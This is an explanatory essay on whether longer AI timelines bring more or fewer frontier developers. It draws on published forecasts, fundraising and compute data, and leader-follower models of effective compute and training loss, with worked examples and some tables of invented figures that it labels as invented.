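# How the length of AI timelines affects the number and spread of frontier AI developers

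## What timelines, frontier developers and diffusion mean

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long artificial intelligence will take to reach a given milestone. The milestone with the largest consequences is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. The length of the timeline affects who can build it, because training a leading model takes money, chips and experienced staff, which a newcomer needs years to gather. Short timelines therefore favour organisations that already have these resources. Longer timelines give others time to catch up, but they also leave time for costs to rise and companies to merge.

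If transformative AI arrives in 2028, its builder will probably be an organisation that already trains the strongest models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or one of a few others. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects that the major players and main technologies would then be the same as today. If it arrives in 2045, the builder could be a company that nobody has founded yet, a government, or a Chinese firm running on Chinese chips. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median year for the full automation of remote work. That is 19 years after 2026, and 19 years before 2026, none of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic existed. Ord thinks that even by 2035 a burst bubble could have eliminated today's overextended leaders, and American export controls could have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. A longer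 timeline could bring more developers, but it could also leave fewer, because 19 years is long enough for training costs to rise until only two or three organisations can afford them.

### Milestones and dates

Forecasters need a precise definition of "transformative" AI before they can predict when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take that to mean that economic growth becomes ten times faster, or that AI automates a large share of mental work. An AI that made half of all people permanently unemployable would qualify under most definitions.

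Sarma and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The term describes ability rather than effects, so such a system could exist inside one company for some time before anyone outside felt much. Sarma and colleagues note that after American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to show across the sector, although software spreads faster than wiring. If one laboratory has the capability in 2030 and the economy changes in 2035, its rivals will have had five years to build the same thing, so the number of developers depends on which year one means.

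The choice of milestone can shift a forecast more than disagreement about technology does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A timeline is best expressed as a probability distribution. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. The median year alone is not enough to work out how many developers to expect, because a person can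 give real weight to both 2028 and 2045, and the number of capable developers may be very different in those two years. The expected number is the sum of *p(t)N(t)* over all years, where *p(t)* is the probability of arrival in year *t* and *N(t)* is the number of capable developers in that year.

### Developers, compute and copies

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the best capability of the day. Anthropic is one, but a bank that builds even an excellent customer-service assistant on Anthropic's model is not. The number of frontier developers depends on the cut-off for "near", so a count of developers within three months of the leader will be smaller than a count of those within a year.

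Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Effective compute adjusts that figure for better algorithms, so that models from different years can be compared. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The formula is *E = A × C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer can therefore fall behind because it lacks chips or because it lacks algorithmic ideas, which spread more easily than chips.

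The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, points out that "the same performance" has to mean the same on some measure. The group uses Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In the group's forecasting model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a constant number of ECI points. In August 2026 the group put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. It also warns that a single figure for training compute is becoming a questionable guide to capability.

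A finished model is a file of parameters, also called weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download that file, run it and modify it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. A company can instead keep the file private and answer customers' requests from its own servers, which lets it cut a customer off.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek also did this, training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on text that R1 had produced. This gave them part of R1's reasoning ability at far lower cost. Open weights and distillation are both channels of diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or run models of a given capability. Neither makes its user a frontier developer, because both only reproduce capabilities that another developer has already reached.

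### Three meanings of concentration

Concentration of AI can mean that few developers are at the frontier, that few owners hold the chips, or that few people can run a strong model. These can change separately. The figures below are invented and describe an industry at two dates six years apart.

| Measure | Year 0 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at the frontier of the day | 8 | 3 |
| Share of AI chips held by the five largest owners | 75% | 60% |
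| Organisations able to run a model as strong as the best of Year 0 | 8 | 20,000 |

Rising costs have forced five developers out of frontier development. Meanwhile, governments and smaller cloud companies have bought chips, which reduces the largest owners' share, and an open-weight release has put the best capability of Year 0 on thousands of private servers. There are now fewer frontier developers, but access to Year 0 capability has spread, which matters to anyone worried about what a criminal group could do with it.

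The reverse can also happen. Five new developers might enter the race and all rent their chips from the same three cloud companies, which would increase the number of frontier developers while concentrating ownership of the hardware. If those developers then reserved their strongest models for a few customers, fewer people could use a strong model than before.

### Lag and capability gap

The distance between a leader and a follower can be measured in time or in score. Suppose a leader reaches 150 points on some index in January and gains 15 points a year. If a follower reaches 150 in September, the lag is eight months. By then the leader is at 160, so the capability gap is ten points.

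When progress is steady, the gap in index points equals the leader's speed multiplied by the follower's lag in time. If the leader's speed changes, the gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. For example, a leader gaining 15 points a year is 10 points ahead of a follower that lags by eight months. If the leader's pace doubles to 30 points a year while the follower cuts its lag to six months, the gap grows to 15 points. The follower is then closer in time but further behind on the index, and a headline could truthfully report either change.

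Lag better measures how long a leader would be the only one with a particular capability, such as the ability to automate AI research. The gap matters more when two systems compete directly, as when one side's AI attacks computer networks that the other side's AI defends. Real-world comparisons are usually given as lags. In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project accepted an estimate that China was about seven months behind on the ECI, which at 15 points a year is a gap of roughly nine points.

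### Where the forecasts stand

By November 2026, published forecasts ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century, and few of them predicted the same event. In April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their dates only slightly and made them conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all judged that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers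 without AI. That date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. According to Sarma and colleagues, the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was predicting AGI in about 2033 in early 2026, using criteria that are easier to meet than many others. The furthest dates come from the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which answered in April and May. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90%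 of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The panel's 2050 date leaves out the 20% of cases in which agreement never comes this century. With those included, the chance of agreement reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, because 50% is five-eighths of the remaining 80%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The 2027 dates also need to move later if a deliberate slowdown is possible, because they assume there won't be one.

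Most of the November shift comes from one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts.

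This relies heavily on one estimate. The doubling concerns "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, so the secrecy that keeps outsiders from checking the estimate also slows diffusion.

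Other observers interpreted the same autumn differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. It finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would predict. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a machine can mark, which are uncommon in company research.

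The late dates are also open to doubt. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. One of those heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, spoke in December 2025 of five to ten years until AGI, but by October 2026 he was giving 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). The panel also answered half a year before METR published. Its dates probably deserve somewhat less weight, but eighteen months of underestimates cannot rule out a wait of twenty years, so it isn't safe to dismiss either 2028 or 2045.

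### Two questions to keep apart

Across that whole range of dates, the number of organisations that can reach the frontier of the day depends on the price of the next record-setting model and on who can pay it. This number can fall while the technology spreads. A separate number is how many organisations can reach a fixed level of capability some time after the leader first reached it. That depends on how far followers lag behind the leader, on open weights and distillation, and on how quickly a given performance gets cheaper, and it will normally grow with the years. If in 2045 two companies are at the frontier and two thousand organisations can run what those two had in 2044, then a longer timeline has brought very few frontier developers and many capable followers.

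## The case that longer timelines bring more developers

People who argue that longer timelines bring more developers expect the newcomers to include organisations that could be the first to build transformative AI, as well as others that follow the leaders.

### Campos's forecasts

*AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) gives an early version of this argument with numbers. Siméon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, developed the ideas, and Amber Dawn Ace wrote them up for him. The post appeared on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and compares a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later.

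| If AGI arrives | Claim | Campos's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | An organisation already trying to build AGI will be the one that builds it | 85% |
| Before 2030 | The supply of compute will still be centralised | 60% |
| After 2030 | More companies will be in the race | 90% |
| After 2030 | Some governments will be in the race | 80% |
| After 2030 | There will be more suppliers of compute | 90% |
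| After 2030 | China will be likelier to lead than before 2030 | 85% |

Campos counted fewer than 15 companies working towards AGI in 2022. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to reach it before 2030, then possibly one of the technology giants, with recent start-ups such as Adept, Inflection and Cohere the least likely. He found it plausible that more than 50 companies would be working towards AGI by 2030.

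The 85% for China is Campos's confidence that China is more likely to lead after 2030 than before, not the chance that it leads. He separately gave only a 35% chance that China catches up by 2035. Similarly, the claim about companies, to which he gave 90%, would be true even if their number rose only from 15 to 16. Misha Yagudin, a commenter on the post, objected that the probability of something being "more likely" doesn't tell a reader how much more likely. His objection was mainly to the post's advice on strategy, but it applies here too. The figure of 50 is more informative, but Campos attached no probability to it. He also warned that he expected to revise many of his estimates.

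Being in the race is a looser standard than being at the frontier. A start-up with thirty employees and a plan to build AGI is in the race, although it may never train a leading model. Campos's figure of 50 companies in the race could be right even if only five of them are frontier developers.

### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, uses a different milestone, the full automation of AI research and development. It describes who would probably be ahead if this came by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In an appendix, each of its two authors gives their own estimates, and one estimates the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

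| Full automation by the end of | Who leads | Chance that the US rather than China wins the race (one author) | Chance that China gains a decisive advantage (the other author) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely a current American front-runner | 95% | 10% |
| 2035 | Probably still the US, but another company or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders | 80% | 30% |
| 2045 | The US and China about equally likely | 50% | 50% |

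Nearly all of this evidence is about which companies lead, not how many there are. If a Chinese company displaces OpenAI, the number of leaders stays the same. The burst bubble that Toby Ord imagines in his Forethought essay would reduce the number of developers until others replaced them. Turnover is good evidence that today's leaders may not lead in 2045, but it doesn't show that there will be more developers.

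The estimates closest to a count of developers are the chances that any country gains a decisive advantage. The first author puts that chance at 90% for 2027, 75% for 2035 and 60% for 2045. The second author's figures for the US and China add up to 95%, 85% and 85% for the same years. Both therefore expect a closer contest in 2035 than in 2027, but only the first expects it to be closer still by 2045. A closer contest may not mean more developers, because the authors also expect AI to improve more slowly after automation on longer timelines, which would make it harder for a leader to pull away from the same number of rivals.

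### What a newcomer needs

Campos based his 85% mainly on accumulated know-how. The leading companies have spent years building large internal code libraries and collections of tricks, and he doubted that a group starting from nothing could match these within a couple of years. That is a good reason to expect incumbents to win if timelines are short, but a weaker reason to expect newcomers to do well if timelines are long. Incumbents keep learning too, so a newcomer would have to learn faster than they do to catch up.

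More time helps newcomers if existing know-how becomes obsolete, or if they can acquire it without repeating the work. AI methods are sometimes replaced. Forethought's Ord points out that nine years before 2026 there were no large language models and no transformers, the architecture they run on. Know-how also spreads when the people who have it leave for other companies. Campos noted in 2022 that senior researchers from leading laboratories had started Adept and Cohere. He thought such companies were fairly likely to reach the state of the art in at least one subfield, but quite likely to lack the compute and money of OpenAI and DeepMind.

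Many more researchers have since left to start rivals. In September, Fortune (2026) described a generation of "neolabs", frontier AI companies launched in the previous two years, many by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, started Ineffable Intelligence, and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines.

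Researchers also leave new laboratories for established ones. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Thinking Machines had lost the researcher Andrew Tulloch to Meta and had then lost five more people. Meta was reportedly offering packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and sometimes billions. New laboratories can offer founders shares that might one day be worth billions. According to Fortune, though, they can't afford to give many employees the cash salaries that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay, and recruits may see their stock options as riskier. Short timelines probably make recruiting even harder for new laboratories, because a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 has little reason to join a company that needs until 2035 to compete.

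Raising the first billion dollars no longer takes long. Ineffable, founded in late 2025, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in its only round so far. Raising enough to compete may take much longer. The forecasting firm FutureSearch gives a median forecast of $4.5 billion for Ineffable's total fundraising by the end of 2028, with a 10% chance of more than $15 billion. It separately forecasts a median date of 2036 for a frontier model from Ineffable, with a real possibility that the company fails or is sold before it builds one. These forecasts are rough judgements about a company that has not yet released a model, a paper or a product. If they are about right, Ineffable would be too late to compete if AGI arrived in 2030, but could be a frontier developer if it arrived in 2045.

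A forecaster at FutureSearch is more sceptical about the whole group and wonders how the new companies hope to compete "if even Google and Meta and xAI can't keep up". Those three already have money, chips and years of experience. If they are still falling behind, a newcomer that acquires the same things by 2035 may fall behind too.

The data centres that Epoch AI has tracked reached one gigawatt of power capacity between 1 and 3.6 years after construction began. At that pace, a company that broke ground in November 2026 would have its gigawatt between late 2027 and the middle of 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. More money can shorten construction further. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus cluster from scratch in 122 days, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). By September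 2025 the cluster drew about 300 megawatts, which was small compared with the gigawatt sites that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had under construction.

Construction time can exclude newcomers in 2027 and perhaps in 2029, but by 2035 anyone with the money will have had time to build, so construction time is no reason to expect more developers in 2045 than in 2035. If construction and fundraising were the only obstacles, most of the entry that a longer timeline allows would happen within the first five to ten years.

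Campos expected states, and defence organisations in particular, to eventually realise how powerful AGI would be and try to build it. Forethought also thinks government control becomes more likely as timelines lengthen. But a state can take control without adding a developer. Haydn Belfield, commenting on Campos's post, compared AI with cyber weapons. He said private contractors in the US and criminals in some other countries did much of the development, but states funded and directed it, and the major states ended up with most of the power. He expected governments to shape advanced AI in a similar way, possibly before 2030, without anything like the Apollo programme.

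Campos replied that he already had in mind states backing private laboratories. His proposed test was whether a national government spent more than a billion dollars in one year on a collaboration with a laboratory to speed up its research. If the US government did that with OpenAI, it would be in the race, but the number of developers would not change. If it merged three companies into a national project, the number would fall by two.

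The remaining mechanism is the supply of chips. Campos expected more companies at every stage of the supply chain, counting only those with more than 1% of their market. His examples were the American start-up Cerebras and the Chinese government's attempt to build a domestic supply chain. More suppliers would help newcomers that today's suppliers refuse to serve, which for now are mainly Chinese firms. They would help other newcomers only if competition lowered prices faster than the leading developers increased the size of their training runs. Campos expected compute to stay centralised before 2030 because of the enormous initial cost of factories and machines, but that cost will still exist after 2030.

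### Planning for a date that nobody knows

A commenter named alexrjl objected to dividing people into those with 5–10 year timelines and those with 15–20 year timelines. He thought the uncertainty made it close to indefensible to have "a timeline" at all instead of a distribution. He added that a two-year shift in someone's median changes their probability of AGI by any particular year by only a few percentage points. The shift must then also have little effect on the number of developers they expect, because that number is an average over all the years in the distribution.

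He suggested asking instead what would turn out to have helped if AGI arrives in 2030. Campos's forecasts about developers fit this approach well because they are already conditional on AGI arriving before or after a given year. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution, but thought that individuals and most organisations would find this too demanding and should plan for a particular date.

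Newcomers matter even under a forecast of short timelines. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's Forethought essay puts 37% of the probability after January 2033, when a laboratory founded in early 2026 would be almost seven years old.

### Why the timeline is short or long

The number of developers can vary widely for the same timeline, depending on what leads to transformative AI. If existing methods keep improving with scale and reach AGI in 2029, the few companies with the largest clusters will build it, as Campos expected. If AGI instead arrives that year because someone finds a much more efficient algorithm, developers may no longer need a large cluster.

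Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considered a class of scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. Her post for the research group AI Impacts lists conditions that would make this likelier:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software limits progress more than compute does.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI.
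- Organisations can't keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

None of these conditions is tied to a particular date. Software, for example, could be the limiting factor in 2029 or in 2045. But the compute available to individuals grows over time, so a longer wait makes Bergal's scenario somewhat more likely if the other conditions hold.

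A discovery that makes AGI cheaper to build can let more developers reach it, because effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical compute (*E = A × C*). In an invented example, AGI needs 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. One leader can afford a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten followers can afford 10²⁶ each, and a hundred small groups can afford 10²⁵ each. If algorithms are 100 times as efficient as the baseline, only the leader reaches the threshold. If a discovery makes them 10,000 times as efficient as the baseline and everyone learns of it, all 111 developers reach it. The leader still has 100 times as much effective compute as each small group, so the discovery makes this level of capability widely attainable without adding any developers to the frontier of the day.

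The weak point in Bergal's scenario is the assumption that "everyone learns of" the discovery. She was extrapolating from machine learning in 2020, when smaller teams could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources and researchers expected to publish. She thought companies would have trouble recruiting if they became secretive, but in 2026 Anthropic redacts evidence that could help its rivals and still recruits. If a leader kept the discovery to itself, the same short timeline would end with one developer. Bergal presented the scenario as an intuition on which she wanted feedback and didn't give it a probability.

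A long timeline also needs an explanation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considered what would follow if companies could no longer get better models simply by using more data and compute in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He called the ceiling on what pretraining alone can achieve the "pretraining frontier" and expected it to fill up quickly:

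1. The leaders stop pulling ahead, and followers, who have usually been a few months or years behind, arrive at the same ceiling.
2. The leaders no longer need so large a share of the best pretraining chips. Lower demand and better chips make it cheaper to reach the ceiling.
3. Researchers at the leading companies see a chance to get ahead on their own and leave to start laboratories.
4. Giant companies have less reason to put billions into one developer, because returns are no longer predictable. Venture capitalists spread smaller sums over many.

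A plateau in AI progress can easily add frontier developers, because the frontier stays at a fixed level of capability while other companies catch up. In this scenario, however, transformative AI lies above the plateau. Forty companies might reach the plateau by 2035, and one of them might then find a way past it. Having so many companies at the frontier would make it harder to predict which one would do so, but would not ensure that many others could follow.

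Caputo himself thought that even a hard ceiling wouldn't last. Companies were already looking for new ways to scale, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers, generating synthetic training data or automating research. These all use a lot of compute, which again favours incumbents. He was writing in early 2025, amid reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. The AI Futures Project's ECI figures for August 2026 show that the general stall hasn't come. His account of crowding is therefore untested, though it could still apply to a later plateau.

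The case also depends on investors staying interested. If leading models stop improving, funders may decide that investing in AI was a mistake instead of backing new entrants. Forethought mentions an AI winter, a period of little progress and little money, in which the valuations of today's leading developers crash. The lack of money would both lengthen the timeline and reduce the number of developers.

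Timelines could also be long because AGI needs a new paradigm. LeCun's AMI Labs is betting against large language models, so it stands to gain if they turn out to be a dead end. Incumbents would lose part of the advantage that Campos described, because many of their tricks are for training such models. But they would keep their chips, data centres and cash, so if the new method also needed enormous compute, they could copy it or buy the company that found it. A new paradigm would make new leaders more likely, but whether it would increase the number of leaders depends on how expensive the new method is.

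Regulation could delay AGI too, and its form would affect how many developers reach the frontier. If governments banned training runs above a fixed size, the leaders would have to stop there while followers caught up, much as they would at Caputo's plateau. Requiring costly testing and a licence would instead protect companies that could afford both. The EU's AI Act, which Caputo discusses, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. A threshold like this exempts small companies until they approach the frontier, when they face the same duties as far richer rivals. American export controls exclude particular countries, however rich their companies are.

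An invented example shows how these causes can change the answer. The percentages are the chances of each cause, given the year of arrival.

| Year of arrival | Cause | Chance | Capable developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Existing methods scale all the way | 85% | 4 |
| 2029 | Cheap algorithmic discovery | 15% | 40 |
| 2045 | Scaling stalls for years, then resumes | 40% | 12 |
| 2045 | New paradigm | 30% | 6 |
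| 2045 | Costly licensing delays everyone | 30% | 3 |

The median number of developers rises from 4 for 2029 to 6 for 2045, but the average falls from 9.4 to 7.5. The average is higher for 2029 because the shorter timeline carries a small chance of a very large number of developers. For someone worried about dozens of reckless developers, that small chance matters more than the median.

### Developers also change the timeline

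The number of developers also affects the length of timelines. In the discussion of his post, Campos guessed that the largest training runs of 2022 cost no more than about $200 million. He thought a country such as France could put $50 billion into AGI and shorten timelines considerably within a couple of years. He advised against publicising the risks of AGI to the general public partly because alarm might bring governments into the race.

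If competition speeds up progress, early AGI is evidence that there were many developers. Suppose the world is equally likely to have 5 or 20 serious developers, and the chance of AGI by 2030 is 20% with 5 developers and 40% with 20. If AGI arrives by 2030, the expected number of developers is 15. If it doesn't, the expected number is about 11. Later entry would have to add more than three developers for the longer timeline to have more developers on average.

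More competitors might also slow AI development. When chips are scarce, twenty companies that each hold a twentieth of the supply can't train as large a model as one company with a quarter of it. Early arrival would then be evidence of a concentrated industry, as Campos expected, but partly because concentration had sped up development.

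## Mathematical models of leaders and followers

Campos, Caputo and Bergal all had to assume how far behind a smaller budget leaves a developer, and whether that gap grows or shrinks over time. Other researchers have modeled the gap with equations. In their models, capabilities spread, but the biggest spender still reaches new ones first. How long its advantage lasts depends on the unit of measurement, because a follower can be catching up in test scores while falling further behind in years.

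### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built the simplest of these models in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. At current hardware prices this buys *b = f_h(i)* operations, which current algorithms turn into performance *p = f_a(b)*. Together these give *p = f_a(f_h(i))*, written *p = f_c(i)*. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Capabilities, such as solving coding problems, are harder to quantify and can appear abruptly.

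Cheaper chips and better algorithms shift the whole curve of performance against investment over time. A given level of performance then costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, someone with $5 could therefore match the 2017 classifier, and someone with $1,000 could aim for a better one. Both effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, which described them for training data.

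Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with a large investor, a company that builds some AI into its products, and an individual. At first, none of them can train an AI model with a certain "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor is far beyond Capability X, because the improvements that bring it within reach of a small budget also raise what a large budget can achieve. Many developers now have Capability X, but the large investor is still the only one at the frontier.

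This example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements and that nobody uses anyone else's models. The follower's lag then has an exact size. Suppose the leader spends *R* times as much as the follower, and a dollar buys *g* times as much effective compute each year. The follower matches the leader's old result once efficiency has grown by a factor of *R*, so *g* raised to the power of the lag equals *R*, and

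lag = ln *R* / ln *g*.

With *g* = 3.92, a 100-fold difference in spending produces a lag of 4.605 / 1.366, or about 3.4 years. A tenfold difference produces a lag of 1.7 years, and doubling the leader's budget adds only half a year.

The lag in this formula does not depend on the date. If these assumptions held, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be 3.4 years behind in both 2028 and 2045. With a longer timeline, more organisations would reach any fixed level of capability, but no more would be at the frontier.

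### Ceilings, lock-in and secrets

Followers can catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can do almost no better. A ceiling can be technical, when the model has extracted everything useful from its training data, or practical, when better performance has no use. A voice-controlled device with a fixed set of commands, for example, gains nothing from recognising rarer words. At either kind of ceiling, the leader's advantage stops growing while the access effect continues to bring followers closer.

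A developer that loses its performance lead can still keep its market. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software so that customers would find it costly to switch, even to an equally good rival. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale. In algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, where the reward comes from beating an opponent, even a tiny advantage can be very valuable. The number of developers able to match the leader can therefore rise even if few of them earn enough to continue.

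Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, mostly in ways that favour the leader. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold from 2013 to 2021, and the largest investors accounted for most of the growth. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When companies withhold new methods, others learn them only through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Companies that design their own chips may also pay less for each operation. Pilz and colleagues do not estimate the size of any of these effects, and their curves are purely conceptual.

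### When one developer's budget stops growing

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, add numbers. They compare a leader whose training budget grows exponentially with a "meek" follower whose budget stays at $1,000. Their measure of performance is loss, the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. They take a scaling law fitted to language models:

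*L* = 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

*C* is effective compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because human text is partly unpredictable. The floor is the same for both developers, so it does not affect the gap between them.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient and hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar. The leader and the follower both benefit, so the follower's effective compute grows 2.8 × 1.4 = 3.92-fold each year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. Both start with 10²⁰ FLOP, which is what $1,000 buys at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Their starting loss above the floor is therefore 1070 × (10²⁰)⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ = 0.850.

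Each year multiplies the follower's loss above the floor by 3.92⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ = 0.809 and the leader's by 14⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ = 0.664. After *t* years the gap is

gap = 0.850 × (0.809ᵗ − 0.664ᵗ).

It starts at zero and eventually returns to zero, because both terms shrink away. It is widest when the two losses are falling at the same speed:

*t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

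The figures below are arithmetic from these parameters, not measurements.

| Years since the budgets were equal | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap | Leader's budget | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | $70,000 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | $580,000 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | $336 million | 4.8 years |
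| 15 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | $195 billion | 7.2 years |

The lag column can also be calculated directly. The follower's effective compute in year *t* equals what the leader had in year *s*, where 14ˢ = 3.92ᵗ, so *s* is about 0.518*t* and the lag grows by about 0.48 years every year. Between the peak and year 10, the gap in loss more than halves while the lag triples. The gap in loss narrows because the leader has less and less loss left to remove, not because the follower speeds up.

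*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, distinguishes a follower's lag from its catch-up time. The lag is how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. In year 10 of the example, the lag is 4.8 years and the leader has about 336,000 times the follower's effective compute. The follower grows only through efficiency gains, so reaching the leader's current level would take it ln(336,000) / ln 3.92 = 9.3 years. Catch-up time is the better guide to how long a leader would have a new capability to itself.

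A loss gap of 0.09 is hard to interpret on its own, so Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 in year 10. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, so such an observer would quickly notice the difference even after a decade of convergence. They also convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and find that the gap in scores rises and falls in the same way. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

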